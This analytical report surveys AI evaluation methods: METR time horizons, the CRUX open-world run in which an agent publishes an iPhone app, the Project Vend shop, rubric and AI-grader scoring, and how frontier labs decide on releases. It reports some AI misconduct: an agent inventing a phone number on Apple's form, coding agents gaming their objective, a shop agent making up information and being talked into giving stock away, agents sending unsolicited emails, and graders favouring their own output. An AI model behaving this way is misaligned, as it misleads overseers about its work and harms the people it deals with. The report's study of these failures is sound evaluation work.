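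The counts are approximate. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the coding from each benchmark's paper, so it would have missed anything the paper didn't describe. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks, and may have an interest in showing that the existing ones fall short. But the model had to support every feature it reported with a quotation, and the shortage is large enough that a fair number of errors wouldn't eliminate it.

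The second column suggests that these features don't inherently resist benchmarking. Researchers have built them into hundreds of tests, and the best-known benchmarks are starting to include them. Only 1 of the 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023 is described as having any of the six, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026. Making the tests realistic is harder, because researchers often have language models play the other people, and simulated customers have turned out to be a poor match for real ones.

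### Tasks longer than a working day

METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

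Such tasks are hard to supply. The tasks used for the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If horizons keep doubling at the current rate, a 27-hour horizon will grow to about 270 hours within a year, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing three people on each of ten tasks of that length would take about 200 working weeks in total, and the models would have improved long before anyone finished.

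METR already has to estimate the human time for tasks that no tester has completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62.

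The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That raises the implied growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold a year.

It is also unclear whether multiplying the length of tasks AI can complete by the same factor always represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

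All these problems arise even when a program can check the answer. Much of AI research also needs judgement, for example about which direction to pursue, and METR has begun to test that too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design could pass the bar without being useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

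Each of these verdicts takes an expert's time and depends on which expert gives it, so a trend is much harder to establish than for coding. Matt Putz of METR expects this to remain true, according to Newsroom America. The horizon for checkable tasks can't substitute for such a trend, because reinforcement learning is also easiest to apply to those tasks, and progress on them may be faster than on other tasks.

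### What makes an evaluation open-world

An open-world evaluation is a close study of one or a few long runs of an agent on a real task, judged mainly by reading the record of what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues describe it by five dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
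| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed when something unrelated to the ability gets in the way |
| Method of evaluation | One average score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

An evaluation can qualify without having every listed feature. In 2025, Anthropic livestreamed Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. The researchers include this evaluation, even though it used a closed computer game, because it was a single long task and people judged it by watching what the model did. Most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours, but Claude spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of it.

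### Publishing an app

Seventeen researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry set up a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly. For the first one, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Programming the app was easier than the rest of the task, which included signing the app digitally, putting a privacy policy online, preparing screenshots, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with its reviewers. The run would count as a success if the app was published.

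The agent consisted of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. It had a virtual Mac and its own accounts for email, code and Apple's developer site. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers then did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count any help it could have avoided.

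The agent built an app for breathing exercises and submitted it within 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it. Kapoor and colleagues had to step in five times:

- Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive messages, such as two-factor login requests, so a person had to approve them.
- A person had to log in to the Apple developer account.
- OpenClaw crashed, and someone restarted it.
- A person approved the final release, as Apple's policy requires.
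- The agent couldn't find login details that it had received earlier.

The researchers fault the agent only for the last of these. When it asked for help, one researcher suggested reusing the old details and completing the two-factor check. The agent then found a stored access key and continued without logging in.

The run cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app accounted for just $25. Checking whether Apple had made a decision accounted for nearly all the rest. The researchers had set OpenClaw to check every 5 minutes instead of its usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400. Someone who saw only the total would have overestimated the cost of making the app by a factor of 40.

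The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which nobody had noticed during the run. The number came from a range reserved for fiction. The agent had asked for help with the login details but not for a phone number. Kapoor and colleagues had told it that they would count requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent one. Apple still published the app, so a test that recorded only that outcome would have missed the invented number.

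Apple's approval is also weak evidence of quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and one screenshot in its store listing has obvious formatting errors. The reviewers raised no objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

A spammer might not care about a broken switch. The set-up has to be done only once, and each further app might then cost about $25 to build and submit. The researchers therefore told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it.

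### A compiler and a shop

Kapoor and colleagues also survey ten earlier experiments. In one, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. But it was less efficient than the standard compiler GCC, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the compiler's code reached around 100,000 lines, bug fixes began to break other features. Users also complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", often a beginner's first program, without extra work.

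Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics looking at the same facts saw a compiler that no professional would release. Carlini's experiment is good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a precisely specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software ready for general use.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers, stock and money. In the first phase, the shop lost a substantial amount of money because Claude planned poorly, made up information and gave excessive discounts. In the second phase, the shop made a profit each week, but staff at *The Wall Street Journal* still talked the agent into giving stock away.

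The compiler agents could find their mistakes by running test suites, while the shop agent had to deal with people who wanted to mislead it. The shop's profit is easy to calculate but hard to compare between runs, because a week of ordinary customers is a very different test from a week of journalists after free goods. Andon Labs has since given an agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where its job includes hiring staff.

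### What one success can prove

One success proves that success is possible, but it says little about how often to expect it. The calculation that set an upper limit after thirty failed attacks also sets a lower limit after successes. At 95% confidence (one-sided), one success in one attempt rules out only rates below 5%, and *n* successes in *n* independent attempts rule out rates below 0.05^(1/*n*):

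| Successes in a row | Lowest plausible success rate | Cost at $1,000 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $1,000 |
| 2 | 22% | $2,000 |
| 5 | 55% | $5,000 |
| 10 | 74% | $10,000 |
| 29 | 90% | $29,000 |

A single success can still be strong evidence when the plausible success rates are far apart. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that agents succeed at publishing an app 2% or 60% of the time. After one success in one attempt, that person should be about 97% sure of the higher rate, since 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97.

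This reasoning fails if people hear only about successes. An agent with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.95^20). If 20 groups each try the same task once and only those that succeed publish, readers may well see one successful run and no failures. Even with a 2% success rate, there would be at least one success about a third of the time. Someone who heard of a success and knew there had been 20 attempts, but not how many had failed, should be only about 75% sure of the higher rate. Tao made a similar complaint about announced results in mathematics.

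How much the success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. At $25 an attempt, a spammer whose agent succeeds 5% of the time pays $500 on average for each published app, which might still be worthwhile. A company using an agent to run its payroll would need a far higher rate. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting the success rate for a given budget, or the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts, when testers can afford the extra runs.

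### Comparison, repetition and human help

Critics can object that open-world evaluations don't compare models, that nobody can reproduce them, and that human help makes the results harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limitations. They recommend stating which ability the run measures, recording every intervention, analysing and releasing the logs, monitoring the agent in real time, doing dry runs first, and reporting the cost.

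None of the six makes models comparable. Two agents that each succeed half the time will get different results in half of all single-attempt comparisons. By the formula for uplift trials, telling a 50% success rate from an 80% one would take about 36 attempts per agent. For the app task, comparing two agents this way would cost about $72,000 and require submitting 72 breathing apps to Apple for review. CRUX has completed several experiments and proposes a new one every month or two, according to Princeton University. But successes on different tasks can't be combined into a success rate for any one task.

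The recommendations help somewhat with reproduction. Other researchers can't recreate the same reviewers and the same ten days, but they can read the released logs and check whether the agent did what the report describes. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and at about three-quarters of a word per token, 100 million would take one person more than two years of full-time reading. Evaluators therefore use AI to search the logs, and they can't be sure of finding everything. Releasing logs can also make later runs harder to compare with the first, because a later agent may find the logs online or learn from them in training.

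Real-time monitoring can at least limit the damage when an agent does something unexpected. The agents in AI Village, a long-running multi-agent experiment, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A monitor might also have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple.

The recommendations deal best with human help. Because the researchers recorded all five interventions, readers can draw their own conclusions. The agent could not publish an app entirely alone, but it came close if readers allow for Apple's rules. Readers still have to decide how to count the crash. The researchers blamed it on the software around the model, but a customer who bought the whole system might not care which part had failed. It's also hard to know how much the hint about the login details helped.

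Human help can determine whether an agent succeeds. In another experiment in the survey, two coding agents had to train a language model to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both produced solutions that only gamed the objective. With human guidance, one succeeded, and its solution could do calculations that had not appeared in training. A report that left out the guidance would have given a very different impression of the agent.

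The list doesn't include announcing a task in advance and reporting the result even if the agent fails, but CRUX intends to publish its plans. If other groups also published theirs, readers could find out whether an impressive run was the only attempt or the best of twenty.

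## Turning judgement into a score with rubrics and AI graders

Nobody can rank dozens of models by closely reading a few long runs, and machine translation once had a similar problem. Two good translations of a sentence can differ in nearly every word, so no answer key can list all the acceptable ones. For decades, researchers had to pay people to read each system's output. In 2002, a team at IBM introduced BLEU, a program that scores translations in seconds, and translation became an ordinary benchmark task. The same might happen to other abilities that seem to resist benchmarks.

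### How BLEU works

BLEU compares a system's output with a reference translation by a person. It calculates the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. With these shares as p₁ to p₄, the score is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The factor b is below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

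Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the plan on Tuesday."

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee rejected the plan on Monday | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.81 |
| On Tuesday the panel turned down the proposal | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output with the wrong day gets a very high score, and the correct paraphrase gets zero.

Researchers accepted BLEU anyway because it was free and gave everyone the same score for the same output. They also applied it to whole test sets, where such accidents partly cancel out. BLEU suited the systems of the time because their output was often garbled, and a system that reproduced longer sequences of words was usually more fluent. *Macro-Average* (2021) notes that BLEU worked well while fluency was the harder goal. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) surveyed 769 papers and found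 that 74.3% used BLEU as their only evidence of quality.

Neural networks then made most output fluent, so the remaining differences between systems were mainly in meaning, which BLEU measures badly. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) concludes that metrics can't replace human evaluation. It cites correlations of up to 0.9 between leading metrics and human judgement across large groups of systems, but a high correlation is easy to get when a group includes some very poor systems. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) ranked BLEU last of 13 metrics that use a reference. The best were neural networks trained on people's ratings of earlier translations.

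WMT, the field's main annual conference, still relies on people for its official rankings. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) presented an automatic ranking, but warned that it might favour some systems unfairly and said that a human ranking would replace it. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly every system and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Researchers have been able to benchmark translation for over twenty years, but only by repeatedly checking and replacing their scoring methods.

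### A rubric for translation errors

The experts in Freitag and colleagues' study did not give each translation a general mark. They used a rubric called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which works like this:

1. The rater reads a passage in context and highlights each error, up to a maximum of five.
2. The rater gives each error a category, such as grammar or punctuation, and a severity.
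3. A fixed table converts the errors into penalty points. A major error costs 5 points, a minor one 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1. Purely subjective objections cost nothing, and a passage too garbled to analyse costs 25.
4. The evaluator averages the points over all passages, and the system with the lowest average wins.

Here is how the rubric would score two invented translations of the same paragraph:

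| Error | Points each | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major: wrong day of the week | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minor: awkward phrase | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Minor: punctuation | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total points** | | **6.2** | **4.0** |

Translation B wins only because of the weights. If the deduction for a major error were less than 2.8 points, A would win. A lawyer might want to deduct 25 points for a wrong date, while someone reading a novel might hardly notice it. Whoever wrote the table chose the same deduction for both readers.

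The rubric seems to help. Freitag and colleagues report that crowd workers who gave each translation a single number ranked human translations below machine ones, while experts using the MQM rubric ranked human translations higher. Both the raters and the method changed, so the rubric may explain only part of the difference.

Splitting a judgement into smaller questions doesn't make raters agree, though. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared the errors that different people marked in the same passages. It used the F1 score, which is 1 if two raters mark exactly the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. The score was 0.51 for any overlapping error, 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.19 for awkward wording. Smaller questions show where people disagree, but some of them are still matters of taste.

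### How closely AI graders match experts

An AI grader can apply the same rubric at a tiny fraction of the cost. Almaghout and colleagues tested four AI graders, and the table shows the best result in each row alongside the agreement between people.

| Type of error | Agreement between people (F1) | Best AI grader's agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.43 |
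| Minor | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The AI graders nearly matched people on major errors but did much worse on minor ones. Translation systems make fewer major errors as they improve, so the ranking of the best systems increasingly depends on minor errors. AI graders may therefore become less useful even if their accuracy on each type of error stays the same. The four graders were Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models, mostly with reasoning switched off, so stronger models might do better.

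AI graders are better at ranking whole systems than at judging single passages, because random mistakes average out over a large test. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI graders were best at ranking systems, but that older metrics using a reference translation beat them on single passages. By contrast, *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), written for the company Cohere, reports that an AI grader did better than a version of BLEU, an older metric, on 24,000 single passages. The grader ordered pairs of translations as people had 51.0% of the time, compared with 43.7% for BLEU. (Ties count as a third outcome, so 50% isn't the chance level.) The results may differ because Cohere used a newer model as grader, or because the WMT test included languages with little training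 data, such as Maasai.

High agreement in one field may not carry over to another. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested translation metrics on chemistry texts, a subject the metrics had not been trained on. Agreement between the metrics and people was 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 between people.

A model that is good at a task also isn't necessarily good at grading it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs. In the paper's own method, a model rewrites a proof as many small parts, each with its own premises and conclusion, then checks each part separately. On research papers with known mistakes, this found more of the mistakes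 and raised fewer false alarms than asking for one overall verdict.

Barkallah and colleagues repeat the whole check up to eight times and accept a proof only if it passes every time. This catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs. If each run wrongly rejected a correct proof 5% of the time, eight independent runs would reject 34% of correct proofs (1 − 0.95⁸).

### When graders favour a style

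AI graders also have systematic preferences. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites research in which AI graders tended to favour their own output and may have penalised creative solutions in literary translation. It adds that studies of AI literary translation rarely check whether graders favour their own work. The generous marks GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI's solutions on OpenProblemBench may be another example. The AI judge of Reddit stories gave every AI story full marks for creativity.

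A single figure for agreement can hide this sort of bias. Suppose experts compare models A and B on 100 tasks and prefer A on 60. One AI grader gets 20% of the comparisons wrong at random, reversing 12 of A's wins and 8 of B's. It agrees with the experts 80% of the time, and A still wins, 56 to 44. Another grader is biased towards B's style and reverses 12 of A's wins but none of B's. It agrees with the experts more often, 88% of the time, but B wins, 52 to 48. Evaluators should therefore report a grader's errors separately for each developer's models.

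### Training against a grader

The bias gets worse when developers use the grader to improve their models. A simple way is to generate many translations of a passage and keep the one the grader scores highest. Freitag and colleagues included systems that picked from as many as 256 candidates this way.

Suppose the candidates' true quality and the grader's errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The grader's scores then have a standard deviation of about 7 (√(5² + 5²)), and the highest-scoring of 256 candidates scores about 20 points above the average. On average, half of that lead is real quality and half is grader error, which the developer has unintentionally selected for.

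Training has the same effect on a larger scale. Kocmi and colleagues trained Cohere's translation model in five steps, one of which used an AI grader's scores as the reward. That step improved some results, especially accuracy of meaning, but worsened translations in a few languages for which the model had little data. They attribute this to the grader's weakness in those languages. Average quality fell from 80.1% to 80.0%, then rose to 81.8% after a further round of training on the problem languages and skills.

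These percentages also come from an AI grader, so a mistake that both graders make would not show up in them. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Cohere tested 14 systems in two ways. Google Translate came third on an older test scored with a specialised metric, but last on the newest WMT test with GPT-5.6 Sol as grader. Some of the difference must be due to the texts, since the newer test is harder. Cohere's own model came first on the newer test, but it was trained partly using AI graders, so a human ranking would be better evidence of its lead.

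### GDPval with experts and with an AI grader

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, was designed for human graders. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a care plan. An expert in the same occupation sees the model's work next to a professional's, without knowing which is which, and decides which is better. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. The experts can consider anything they notice, including faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric.

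These comparisons are slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an experimental AI grader. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI said the grader was not yet reliable enough to replace experts.

GDPval-AA, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, is an automatic version that uses the 220 tasks OpenAI made public.

| | GDPval | GDPval-AA |
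|---|---|---|
| Who grades | Experts in the occupation | An AI grader |
| What the grader compares | A model's work and a professional's | Two models' work |
| Result | Share of wins and ties | A rating, as on Arena |
| To add a new model | Hire experts again | Run the program again |

The automatic version is much easier to repeat, but it compares models with each other. A model with a 100-point lead over another on GDPval-AA should win about 64% of their comparisons. That lead doesn't show whether either model's work is as good as a professional's, unless the professional's work is also in the comparison.

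Experts wrote the GDPval tasks and graded the original version, which may lead people to trust the GDPval-AA rating. But OpenAI measured the 66% agreement between AI and expert grading on the work of 2025 models, using a different grader. As models improve, their mistakes may become harder for an AI grader to spot, as happened with minor translation errors. To check, experts would have to regrade a sample of work from each new generation of models, which is still much cheaper than having them grade everything.

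### Predicting results on untested tasks

No set of tasks can cover everything people will ask of a model. ADeLe, published in *Nature* in 2026, tries to predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't attempted. Experts wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. A language model uses the rubrics to rate the level of each demand in a question. Researchers then record how often a model succeeds at each level of each demand, and compare this profile with the demands of a new question.

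The ADeLe Team tested the method on 15 models. When a model got one question right and another wrong, ADeLe had given the first a higher chance of success about 80% of the time, on kinds of task that had not been used to fit the predictions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new questions from familiar kinds of task, the figure was only slightly higher, at about 82%.

ADeLe can also show what existing benchmarks measure. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team compared the abilities its designers claimed to test with those its questions tested in practice. The overlap was at most 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. These results depend on the team's list of abilities and its reading of the designers' claims, but they support the suspicion that many benchmarks have poor construct validity.

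The team chose the 18 demands beforehand instead of deriving them from models' scores, because a statistical search can't find an ability that all current models share. Such an ability causes no differences between their scores. Earlier searches found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and tests.

The method could help companies predict whether a model can handle a new kind of work, but someone still has to define success on that work. A predicted 70% chance of writing a good story means little until somebody decides who judges the story. The newest of the 15 models were OpenAI's o1 and others of its generation, so the figures may not hold for current models.

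### Tests that models write

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) focuses on the tasks rather than the scoring. One model acts as a "scientist" that invents tests for another. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new one and writes its instructions and scoring method. A filter removes proposals too similar to existing tasks. The other model attempts the rest, and a program or an AI grader scores its answers.

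With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple edits to a sentence, one after another. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks valid. The automatic scores matched people's verdicts fairly well (F1 of 0.86), though they were slightly too high, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks.

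One published success shows how easily a flawed task can go unnoticed. GPT-4o had to identify an object from three views. The front view showed a 4-by-4 square topped by a triangle 3 units high. The most natural reading is that the object is 7 units tall, but the side view gave its height as 5. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

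Once the tasks exist, they work like any other benchmark, and Lu and colleagues reused all 1,330 to test a weaker model. The method's main advantage is that people don't have to think of every task themselves. About a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. But the method can't reliably test a model on work that its grader doesn't understand.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, checked whether tests written and graded by AI rank models as people do. For about $5, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 questions in English, and the same model then graded the answers. The resulting ranking agreed with Arena's on 86% of model pairs. For translation, agreement with WMT's human rankings was 79%, slightly below the 81% to 83% that established metrics reached on professionally written tests. These results are impressive for the price, but the 86%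 measures agreement with Arena's voters, who tend to like long answers, so the ranking may also be biased towards them.

### Can ability exist without an evaluator?

A sceptic could say that all of these methods still depend on human judgement. Whoever writes a rubric decides what counts as good work, and whoever chooses an AI grader decides whose preferences to copy. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, go further and argue that a claim about a model's intelligence means nothing unless it names an evaluator.

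The idea comes from cryptography. A coin toss is random enough to settle an argument between friends, but not if one of them has sensors and a computer that can predict how the coin will land. Cryptographers therefore call numbers pseudorandom if a given class of observers can't tell them apart from truly random ones.

Murty and colleagues define a capability μ as a source of acceptable answers, such as a competent translator. An evaluator e puts questions to either the model g or the source μ, without knowing which, and then accepts or rejects it. The evaluator's power to tell them apart is

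dist(g, μ) = |P(e accepts g) − P(e accepts μ)|.

If this is no more than a small number ε, the evaluator can't distinguish the model from the real thing. The full definition applies to a method of training models, because the researchers regard intelligence as the ability to learn many capabilities. The method and the evaluator learn from separate samples of a capability. The method is pseudointelligent, relative to a class of evaluators and a set of capabilities, if for every capability in the set it produces a model that passes with probability at least 1 − δ.

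Suppose a general reader accepts a professional's translations of chemistry papers 95% of the time and a model's 93% of the time. The distance is 0.02, so with ε = 0.05 the model passes. A chemist accepts the professional's translations 90% of the time and the model's 60% of the time. The distance is now 0.30, so the model fails. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which reader has measured the model's true ability.

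As developers spend more on models, evaluators need more resources too, or models will pass simply because the tests are weak. Evaluators also can't rely on a model alone to check its own answers. The same error may lead GPT-4o both to give a wrong answer and to mark it correct, which is why the human survey was so important to Lu and colleagues' study.

The argument is convincing as a rule for reporting results, but it doesn't show that benchmarks for open-ended work are impossible, because a named evaluator can be a fixed program that anyone can run. A relative definition also works in cryptography, because cryptographers can require that no efficient algorithm can tell the difference. Nobody has a comparable class of evaluators for translations or legal briefs, so people have to agree on particular ones.

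The definition also assumes a source of acceptable answers. That is reasonable for chemistry translation, where a professional can supply them, but most of the disagreement about short stories is over which ones are acceptable.

### Which obstacles go away

Rubrics and AI graders can remove two obstacles to benchmarking, the cost of human judges and the difficulty of repeating results. GDPval-AA can rank a new model without paid human graders, and two laboratories that use the same grader, instructions and settings should get nearly the same result. Work on which experts largely agree, such as spotting serious translation errors, then has little resistance to benchmarking. A prediction in 2001 that open-ended translation could never have a benchmark would have been wrong within a year.

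When experts disagree about how good an answer is, these methods move the argument from each answer to the earlier choice of rubric weights or grader. This is an improvement because the choice is public and others can test a different one. In the example of the wrong day, a reader who would deduct 2 points for a major error can recalculate the scores and see that translation A wins.

Rubrics and AI graders leave some obstacles unchanged. A rubric can't include the criterion that Ruth discovers only when she reads a draft, and an AI grader can't determine today which theorem other mathematicians will still be using in ten years. Better grading also doesn't make it safe to publish a realistic test of a dangerous ability.

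Fiction is probably the most open case. A publisher could train a grader on the choices of a named group of readers, freeze it, and score every new model with it. This would be a repeatable benchmark of how much those readers would like a model's stories. It would count as a benchmark of good writing only if other people accepted those readers' taste as the standard. Translation researchers accepted BLEU in this way for a time, though they didn't think it involved any understanding of the sentences.

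## Making decisions when no agreed benchmark exists

A company that has trained a new model must decide whether to release it, even if nobody agrees on how to test for the ability that worries people most. Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds by describing dangerous abilities in words, and they promise stronger precautions for any model that reaches one. Their staff collect what evidence they can and decide whether the model fits the description.

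The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. At the Critical level, precautions must start during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends precautions, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2

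Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. As Anthropic defined them for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at the CB-1 level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the CB-2 level could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In November 2026, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

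Automated tests could add little to that judgement, because Mythos Preview had already saturated many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests in April. The model's system card, which reports its safety tests, listed only one automated test relevant to CB-2, alongside probing by experts and two uplift trials. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of the case for clearing that later model depended on people seeing it fail to show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas and give well-calibrated technical advice.

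The evidence on Mythos 5.2 was similar. Teams used the model to write reports on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored the reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the system cards of major models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results:

| Evidence | Result | Points towards CB-2? |
|---|---|---|
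| Feasibility of the reports | No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 | No |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| Participants who said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 | Yes |
| Quality of the model's judgement | It cited loosely relevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were | No |
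| Problems with the software around the model | Significant | Unclear, since they may have lowered the scores |

If the teams had 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies the model made the work about 7.5 times faster. But both time figures are guesses about work that nobody did, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed badly. The low feasibility scores matter more, because a team that quickly produces an unworkable plan still needs the expert. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but wants to know how high the numbers would need to have been to change it.

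Anthropic has also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the newer wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. When it later assessed Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, though the model might well have met the threshold under the old wording.

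Several judgments have been close. Anthropic called its judgment on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones and held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explained that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

Anthropic didn't base the terms of release on the verdict alone. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic took these precautions against misuse in biology without concluding that the model had reached CB-2.

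### How a sudden jump could go unnoticed

Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

Steady scores can be misleading. Suppose a project needs five abilities, and a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of the first four but only a 5% chance at the fifth, which is choosing an idea that will work. If the chances are independent, the whole project succeeds about 4% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.05). If a new tool raises the fifth chance to 80%, the average across the five abilities rises from 77% to 92%, which looks like ordinary progress, but the project now succeeds 65% of the time, sixteen times as often as before.

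Mythos 5.2's low feasibility scores and poor judgement could be a bottleneck of this kind. If so, evaluators should track the weakest ability separately and test it again whenever better tools appear, including after release. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* makes a related proposal that companies keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines but add warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Warning levels would suit decisions like the one on Mythos 5.2, where the company was already adding safeguards below the red line.

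### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, already used in aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for AI safety cases. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

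OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company controls a model from training to release. A model goes through three stages: research in isolation, use by staff, and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

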